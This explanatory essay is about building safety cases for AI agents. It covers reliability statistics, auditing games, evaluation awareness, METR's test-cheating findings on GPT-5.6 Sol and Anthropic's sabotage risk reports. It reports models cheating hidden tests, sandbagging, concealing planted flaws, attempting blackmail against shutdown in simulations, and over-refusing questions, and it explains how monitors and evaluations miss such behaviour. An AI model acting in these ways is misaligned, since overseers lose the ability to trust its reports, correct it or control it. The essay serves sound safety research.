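An assessor can hardly start from a high probability that the model behind the gate is faultless. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that AI systems do fail in operation, so it uses a weaker belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a relatively strong belief of this kind could reduce the testing a self-driving car needs to a feasible amount.

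Such a belief also limits how low a failure rate the tests can support. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general method in which the assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and assigns each range a probability. If the only range with a justified probability is "below 1 in 1,000", the assessor has to allow for the rate being no lower than 1 in 1,000. No clean record, however long, can then support a claim of a lower rate. The operator would need some justified confidence that the rate is much lower, and nobody has a proof about the agent's judgement that could provide it.

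The calculations so far also assume that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if this assumption may be wrong and other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor should eventually become less confident as the clean record grows. For example, suppose the agent is one of two kinds. A good agent fails on one task in a million, independently each time. A bad agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that makes it fail every task, and otherwise never fails. The chance of completing 10 million trials without a failure is about 1 in 22,000 for a good agent and 99.9% for a bad one. A perfect record is therefore evidence that the agent is the bad kind, which has the higher average failure rate.

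In this example, the clean record also shows that this particular agent doesn't have the flaw, so the operator could relax. The danger is a flaw that appears only under conditions that were absent from every test but may occur next year, such as a heatwave.

### What deployment adds and what it spoils

Deployment provides far more trials than any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. By the rule of three, a billion tasks without a failure would put the failure rate below 3 in a billion.

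But a task counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Suppose a monitor catches a share r of the failures, and catches each one independently of the others. The chance that a task both fails and sets off the monitor is rp, so after n tasks without an alarm,

$$(1-rp)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{rn}.$$

If the monitor catches half of all failures (r = 1/2), the upper limit on the failure rate after n tasks without an alarm is 6/n. A million such tasks then show that the failure rate is below 6 in a million, and supporting a claim of one in a million takes six million tasks. If the monitor catches only 1% of failures, supporting the same claim takes 300 million.

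The operator can estimate r by planting faults. If the control room catches all 20 planted faults, r is at least 86% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies to real faults only if they are as easy to notice as planted ones, and the most dangerous real faults may be the hardest to notice.

Medicine has long dealt with this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. After a drug goes on sale, doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites official guidance not to use these reports to calculate how often side effects occur. User complaints about an AI model are much the same kind of evidence.

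An intervention can hide a failure too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor that brakes a self-driving car. If the car stops safely, nobody can see whether it would have crashed otherwise, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened. The grid operator has the same problem whenever the control room reverses a suspicious change. Salako and Muhammad also show that if the records list failures without their type, such as a missed danger or a false alarm, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

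The way an agent is used also changes. Suppose the agent has completed a million clean tasks, but 1% of next year's tasks will be of a kind it has never met. The record limits the failure rate on familiar tasks to about 3 in a million but provides no evidence about the new ones, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1%, more than 3,000 times the limit the operator had calculated.

An attacker can make failures more frequent by choosing the inputs. If one request in a billion gets past the model's safeguards, ordinary users will rarely send it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. A failure rate measured on ordinary users is then of little use for predicting how often the model will fail under attack.

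Finally, developers keep updating their models. If the operator installs a new version every two months, each version completes about 1,700 merges, and its own record can't establish a failure rate below about 1 in 560. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the program becomes. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying over part of the old record, but these require evidence that the change was an improvement.

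They also describe a more careful way to use deployment, called "confidence bootstrapping". The operator starts with a small deployment and expands it only as clean operation justifies more confidence. This limits the damage while evidence accumulates, provided early failures are small enough to survive. After 10,000 clean merges, even an operator with no prior belief can assign a 91% probability to the next 1,000 being clean.

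### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 requests for instructions on making a poison gas, and the model refuses them all. Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from such a test by measuring each request's chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call its "elicitation probability". A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it normally refuses may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. For one specific answer, the developer can calculate this chance from the probabilities that the model gives to each word, without seeing the model produce the answer.

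The next step is to see how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, suggests that for large n

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate both from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of succeeding, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two thirds. At 100,000 requests it will be about 1.8, a chance of about 1.7%. The developer can forecast that the most effective of 100,000 requests will work about once in 60 attempts, even if none of the 1,000 test requests has worked.

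To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

Of these forecasts, 72% were correct to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. When the samples contained 900 requests and the deployment 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of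 magnitude.

The direction of the error matters most for a safety case, because a forecast that is too low underestimates the danger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so a safety case that relied on them would still need a wide margin.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether some instruction from a business customer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a harmful action, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They generated 100,000 such instructions and measured the model's choices with multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the sample had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to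 multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

They extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones spans six. They expect the method to extend that far, but didn't test this because it would have meant generating millions or billions of requests. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new purposes for it.

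*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries. It uses 309 queries in 25 wordings each, with 30% serving as the test and 70% as the deployment.

Other recent work measures small probabilities when there are too many possible harmful answers to list. In importance sampling, a developer draws answers from an altered model that produces harmful ones more often, and gives each harmful answer a smaller weight to compensate. If the real model produces an answer one time in a billion and the altered model one time in 100, each occurrence counts as one ten-millionth. A thousand samples from the altered model will contain about ten occurrences, enough for a rough estimate.

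*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the main danger, which it calls "under-coverage". Suppose the real model has a second way of failing that occurs once in a million samples, and the altered model shows it only once in 100,000. A thousand samples from the altered model will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be about 1,000 times too low.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers with the original model instead of the altered one. They pause at intervals and spend more of the remaining samples on the unfinished answers that seem, from the model's internal activity, to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of nine steps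 has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has occurred, the whole series has a 1 in a billion chance, and a few thousand samples at each step are enough to measure it. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which is appropriate for a safety case.

These methods work best when failures give some early sign. An agent that reasons normally about a change and then approves it because it misread one number may give no sign until the last line.

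The operator could apply them to the grid agent by measuring the probability that the agent would approve each of the 5,000 old changes with planted faults. If the highest probabilities rise steadily with the number of changes, the operator can forecast a bad merge before the first one happens. The forecast would not have covered the heatwave rule, because none of the old changes dealt with a failure of that kind.

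## Controlled experiments: do evaluations find what is there?

A larger sample doesn't help if the test could never have shown the fault. If the operator tests the grid agent and sees no bad behaviour, they can conclude that such behaviour is absent or rare only by also assuming that the test would probably have shown it. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares safety evaluations to laboratory experiments, whose readers learn to ask what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

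Researchers can test this premise by planting a flaw in a model and counting how often auditors who don't know the flaw find it. (In the replay of old changes, the operator planted faults in the code the agent reviews. Here the flaw is in the model itself.) Let s be the detection rate, the share of flawed models that a test exposes, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. If the operator gave the agent a probability π of having a dangerous flaw before the test, then after a clean result

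$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

With π at 10%, a detection rate of 80% and no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw to about 2.2%. If the test also flags 80% of sound models, the probability stays at 10%, because flawed and sound models are then equally likely to produce a clean result. The behaviour claim has an allowance of 1 in 30,000. If any such flaw would cause a harmful merge within the year, the test could miss only about 3 in every 10,000 flawed models to stay within that allowance.

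### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group prepares a model with a hidden flaw and other groups try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model trained to pursue high scores from its training process and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send it messages. This suggests that access matters, but if one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

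All four teams examined a flawed model, so the game could not show how often auditors would wrongly flag a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability in some evaluations. The other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A separate team had 160 person-hours to tell the flawed models from the sound ones.

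The auditors flagged all three sound models and missed one of the two flawed ones, so they were right about one model in five. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the flawed model they had missed, but their final verdicts were still right for only two of the five. Flagging every model would have done equally well. The sample is too small for Taylor and colleagues to estimate detection rates, but the false alarms suggest that strange behaviour in a transcript is not enough to identify a flawed model.

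After training on a single correct example from the relevant test, both flawed models showed their full ability. Some sound models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But getting the full score is more useful for a safety case, because a developer needs it to know what the model can do, and often doesn't need to know why the first score was low.

*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the game thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it.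 They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten to be right. The auditor could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool.

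| Additional tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: a helper model writes many openings, and the target continues them outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: a helper model sets up conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: a helper model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
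| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: a change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Even the best tool missed more than 40% of the behaviours. The scoring was also generous, since a real auditor with ten suspicions has no answer key and would have to investigate all ten. Stronger models than Haiku 4.5 were available, though, and a better auditor would probably find more. None of the 56 models was sound, so the results don't measure how often the tools raise false alarms.

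### What kind of access helps

The most successful tools didn't need the model's weights, but they did need more control than an ordinary chat window gives. For instance, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would have seen nothing suspicious. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they were from Anthropic, and the auditing agent followed up the clue. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the tools that read the model's internals helped.

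Those tools did better with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent detected this scepticism in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, raised this to 8 by pointing the agent towards AI policy. An activation oracle, a second model trained to describe the first one's internal activity in words, raised it to 14.

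On average, though, looking inside the models helped only with the easier targets. Among models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points compared with chat alone.

One reason is that an agent can have good evidence and fail to use it. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered text completion without the helper model, the agent did not try it in two thirds of its runs. Petri's summaries plainly described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery. Petri also distracted the agent from other leads. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes with a model that withheld information to protect animals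 fell from 60 to 37. An audit that uses several methods independently should therefore find more than an audit that uses only the best method.

Outside evaluators have often had much less access than the auditors in these games. For example, METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk assessment relied solely on the company's own report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes acknowledge in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. This lets METR ask questions it couldn't ask before, but the games give little reason to assume that access alone will answer them.

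### Models that recognise a test

The models in *AuditBench* hid their planted behaviour because researchers had trained them to. A model that recognises a test could behave differently without that training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

Anthropic now measures evaluation awareness from the model's internal activity as well as from what it writes. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signs of awareness seem connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts from an automated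 audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (Anthropic's figures are not comparable with those from the OpenAI run, because the methods differ.)

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed what the model did. This makes the 43% hard to use. Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognition has nothing to do with what the test is about. The rate of misbehaviour in tests would then be 57% of the true rate, and the operator could correct for this by multiplying by 1/0.57, or about 1.75. That is a small correction in a safety case where other numbers are uncertain by a factor of ten.

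But whether the agent recognises a test probably depends on the test. A request to rename a variable looks like ordinary work, while a chance to black out a city using a password left in an open file looks staged. If the agent recognises every scenario in which it could do serious harm, its good behaviour there is no evidence of how it would behave in scenarios it didn't recognise, and multiplying by 1.75 doesn't correct for that.

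Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test and its scoring. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, but its experiments suggest that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is measuring. A model that believes a test is about persistence may treat a warning as an obstacle to overcome. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the scores could help a customer choose between two models even if neither score was an accurate failure rate.

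Researchers can investigate the effect more directly by suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. In activation steering, they find a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes two kinds of prompt, such as tests and real work, and then add or subtract that pattern while the model runs. Repeating the same test with and without steering shows whether the model behaves differently when signs of a test influence it less. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had deliberately made evaluation-aware, and showed that steering could make it act as if it were deployed. Because they had created the difference in behaviour themselves, they knew how the model should behave if steering worked.

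If steering makes a natural model such as the grid agent approve more bad changes, researchers can't tell whether it has revealed how the agent behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it or has simply damaged the agent's judgement. *AuditBench* shows that this is a real problem, since models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. Researchers should therefore also steer the model with unrelated patterns of the same strength. If those cause just as many bad approvals, the original result reveals little about the agent's awareness of being tested.

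The other remedy is to make tests more realistic. The operator can update the dates in the old changes, but a simulated control room that reports impossible line loads would still reveal that it is a test. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next, so this work has to be repeated for each new model.

In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave two reasons to doubt that the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. One was evaluation awareness, and the other was that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour.

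### Trying hard enough

Even a model unaware of being tested may fail to show its full ability if the evaluators use poor prompts, give it the wrong tools or allow it too few attempts. Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

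Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the grid agent could approve a harmful change by mistake, the operator needs the rate for one attempt, because a later correct attempt would not undo a blackout. The rate over many attempts matters when an attacker wants the agent's help to write malicious code and can test each version. Anthropic once planned to count a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the company reasoned that someone could probably improve such a model to succeed much more often.

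A company that wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability has an incentive to put less effort into elicitation, and outsiders usually can't see how hard it tried. Some developers admit the problem. Anthropic (2025), for example, stated in its pilot risk report that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the abilities a model would need for sabotage. This weakens any inability argument, because such arguments depend on good elicitation.

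### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

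GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

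| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose the model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR discards the five cheating attempts, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. The 50% time horizon would be below 16 hours by the first method and above 16 hours by the other two.

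None of the three rules is clearly correct. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far more capable than its rivals.

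Cheating does not always matter this much. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in one set of Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Cheating becomes a serious problem for scoring when it is concentrated in the few tasks that determine the result.

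The cheating may matter more to the grid operator than any of the time horizons, because an agent that is good at working out what hidden tests check can write changes that pass the gate without doing what they are supposed to do.

### Single prompts and refusal rates

Some tests can't find a flaw no matter how often they are run. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), which makes recommendations based on the company's own experience, warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it" and identifies single-prompt tests as a particular weakness. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's explanation that people get harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth.

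Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who wants help with a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, but the whole conversation reveals an intention to target vulnerable people. A single-prompt test cannot detect a flaw that appears only after several messages.

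Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. The grid operator could use the same method by having a simulated engineer submit a series of changes, each acceptable on its own, that together disable an alarm.

An evaluation can use the wrong measure as well as the wrong prompts. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, even though it gives no help to people who need it. Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals too. For the grid agent, these would include rejecting a needed repair.

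AI judges introduce further errors. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that they can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers and prefer models from their own developer. A judge may call an answer safe because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions immediately follow. Anthropic's post is advice rather than an experiment, so it doesn't establish how common these errors are. Developers can find out by having human experts grade a sample of the same answers, which Anthropic also recommends.

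### Calibrating a test with planted flaws

The best reply to the failures described so far is that every measuring instrument makes errors, and an evaluation with a known detection rate could still support a safety case. To estimate that rate, a developer could plant flaws in copies of its own model, run its usual evaluations and report how many they found. Anthropic used trials of this kind as part of the argument in its 2025 pilot risk report. They are worth doing, if only because an evaluation that misses obvious planted flaws can't be trusted to find subtle natural ones.

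The detection rate depends heavily on how the flaw was introduced. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51.3% of them when the researchers had used descriptive documents and the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% when they had used example conversations and the stronger training. For this harder group, no tool raised the rate by more than about two percentage points above chat alone. Because the rate more than halved when the same flaws were planted differently, we should not expect it to stay the same for flaws that nobody planted.

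It isn't even clear whether the rate would rise or fall. Narrow training alters a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, so a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed gradually during normal training. But a planted flaw can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained the underperformance directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that underperformed deliberately without such training might reveal this in its written reasoning, unless it also hid it.

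Suppose the operator's evaluations find 95% of planted flaws. The operator is 80% confident that natural flaws are equally easy to find, and otherwise expects to find only 30% of them. (These figures are invented.) The overall detection rate is then

$$0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.3=0.82.$$

The evaluations miss 18% of natural flaws on average, more than three times the 5% of planted flaws they miss. Even if they found every planted flaw, they would still miss 14% of natural ones, because the remaining doubt is about natural flaws. Trials with more planted flaws of the same kind can't reduce that doubt. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend planting flaws in many different ways, which would at least show how much the detection rate varies.

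A detection rate also stops being accurate if the developer uses the test to guide training. The blogger nostalgebraist raises this problem in *nostalgebraist's shortform*. Developers run the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training, adjust the training when a snapshot fails, and may release the model once it passes enough evaluations. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of catching each flawed snapshot, independent of the others. If a developer tests ten flawed snapshots, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The developer can reduce this effect by holding some tests back until the end of training.

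METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators couldn't tell whether this had happened from ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

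Evaluators can also estimate a detection rate from natural flaws by comparing independent audits. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one audit finds ten flaws in a model, another finds twelve, and eight are the same, the second audit has found eight of the first audit's ten. This suggests that the second audit detects 80% of flaws and that the model has about 15, of which the two audits together have found 14. The estimate is too optimistic if some flaws are hard for both audits to find, such as flaws that disappear whenever the model recognises a test.

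## Observation: evaluating models that are already deployed

A flaw that disappears whenever a model recognises a test may still show up in its real work. Suppose the grid agent has been in service for a year, and the operator has a log of its 10,000 merges and of what happened after each one. The operator could use this log in four ways:

- To refute an earlier claim. One merge that disabled an alarm would be enough to refute the behaviour claim.
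- To test a safeguard. The operator can run the bad merge through a new monitor and see whether the monitor raises an alarm. To conclude anything about other bad merges, the operator has to argue that they would look similar.
- To estimate a failure rate. For this, the operator needs to know how many failures nobody noticed.
- To support a claim about a successor. The log describes the old version of the agent, so the operator has to show that the new version resembles it in the ways that matter.

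Claims about a successor model rest on many assumptions, unlike refutations, which need hardly any. Developers would especially like to make such claims because a new model has no record of its own on the day it is released.

### Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and finished a "pilot sabotage risk report" about it that October. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of analysis that drew on information from hundreds of people. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, which excludes deliberate misuse by people. The company wrote the report as practice for more dangerous models; its rules didn't yet require one, because Opus 4 was below the relevant capability threshold.

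The argument rests on three claims. Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. On such tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of what it has done, even when told to. It is also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations, though it may still misbehave in rare situations. Clymer and colleagues would classify the first two claims as inability arguments and the third as a trustworthiness argument. Monitoring and security add a control argument.

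The evidence for unreliability includes mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and calls to software functions that don't exist. To test for concealment, Anthropic used SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete a harmful side task during an ordinary job without a monitor noticing. Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task when it wrote out its reasoning. To examine the model's goals, Anthropic ran an audit with more than a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human questioning. In extreme simulated situations, the model sometimes tried to blackmail people who wanted to shut it down, but it nearly always described its actions openly.

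The audit is good evidence about the model's goals only if the model couldn't fool the auditors, so a mistake about concealment would also weaken the claim about goals.

Anthropic then considers nine ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as holding back on safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code, and distorting the information that reaches government decision-makers. For each, it lists the obstacles and rates them as weak, moderate or strong. It was least able to rule out a model leaking the company's secrets, which is also the route furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

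Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". It gives no number because the people involved could not agree on one. This is honest, but without a number nobody can compare the result with a threshold such as the grid operator's 1 in 10,000.

### What the model's record contributed

Although Opus 4 had been in use for months, Anthropic left out most of the evidence from its deployment. The company wanted an argument it could reuse for later models, which would have no such evidence at release.

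Anthropic made an exception for evidence about whether its tests work. If Opus 4 had behaved well only during tests, or if the tests had missed some important kind of misbehaviour, Anthropic would expect surprises after release. It found one that it considered worrying. Before release, tests with short conversations had suggested that the model responds sensibly to users with delusions, because it gently disagrees with them early on. A larger investigation after release found that in longer conversations the model often starts to agree if the user keeps insisting. Anthropic judged that this had no bearing on sabotage.

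Anthropic also relied on the record of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The faults it showed in real use, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, had generally appeared in testing too. Researchers had spent several person-years looking for signs of dangerous goals without finding a viable attempt at sabotage.

The value of this evidence depends on who was watching. A trial monitoring system covered a large majority of employees' work with Claude Code, and people checked a small sample. Otherwise, Anthropic relied on code review, employees' reports of odd behaviour, and outside complaints. It didn't consider any of these strong evidence alone, but thought that together they would probably expose a model that attempted many acts of sabotage. They would be much less likely to expose a single careful attempt.

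Even good records would not reveal a model's dangerous goals if it behaved well in deployment because it hadn't yet had an opportunity worth taking. Anthropic thought Opus 4 would need implausibly sophisticated reasoning to behave this way. That was reasonable for a model that made mistakes in two-digit arithmetic, but the argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

### METR's review

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. It fully accepted the claim about reliability but only "mostly" agreed with the other two claims. It mainly objected that a model may not need to write anything down to pursue a simple hidden goal. Training could make concealment a habit, much as a person can avoid a subject without planning to.

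This objection became stronger during the review. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic at first called any such pressure negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic attributes the error to internal miscommunication. Its staff had written and reviewed a long safety argument, but they discovered that one of its premises was doubtful only after an outsider asked about it.

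The review also had limits. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check that their accounts matched, but managed to interview only one before publication. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

METR's advice on evidence from deployment is the most useful part for a safety case. It told Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that finding nothing concerning would be stronger evidence, and to test its monitors on incidents already identified by people. METR was not impressed that Anthropic's auditors had found flaws planted in other models, because those flaws were common and easy to trigger. It still agreed with the conclusion, largely because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 was not very capable.

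### Later reports and tests by rivals

By the time the pilot report appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it acknowledged that the report covered neither. A report that takes six months to produce will often describe a model that its developer has started to replace.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, within days of the model's release. Its argument starts from prior expectations, and the first it lists is experience with earlier models. According to METR, Anthropic claims that any model it trains by its current standard practices in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals. The alignment assessment then looks for evidence against this claim in Opus 4.6. It includes interpretability, which the 2025 audit had hardly used, and monitoring of pilot use inside and outside the company.

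Pilot use is a good compromise between testing and deployment. The tasks are real, so they contain fewer cues that the model is being tested, and the model could harm only a small number of people. Salako and Muhammad's "confidence bootstrapping" works similarly.

Outside review became more regular in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, from 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to change accordingly. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk from models that automate AI research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several companies, none of which had the right to approve the text before publication. METR considers this better than earlier arrangements but acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

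Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on four OpenAI models already in use, and OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. A rival has no reason to avoid questions that would embarrass the developer, and the developer won't have trained the model on the rival's private tests. But such an exchange happens once, after release, and the two companies' methods are similar.

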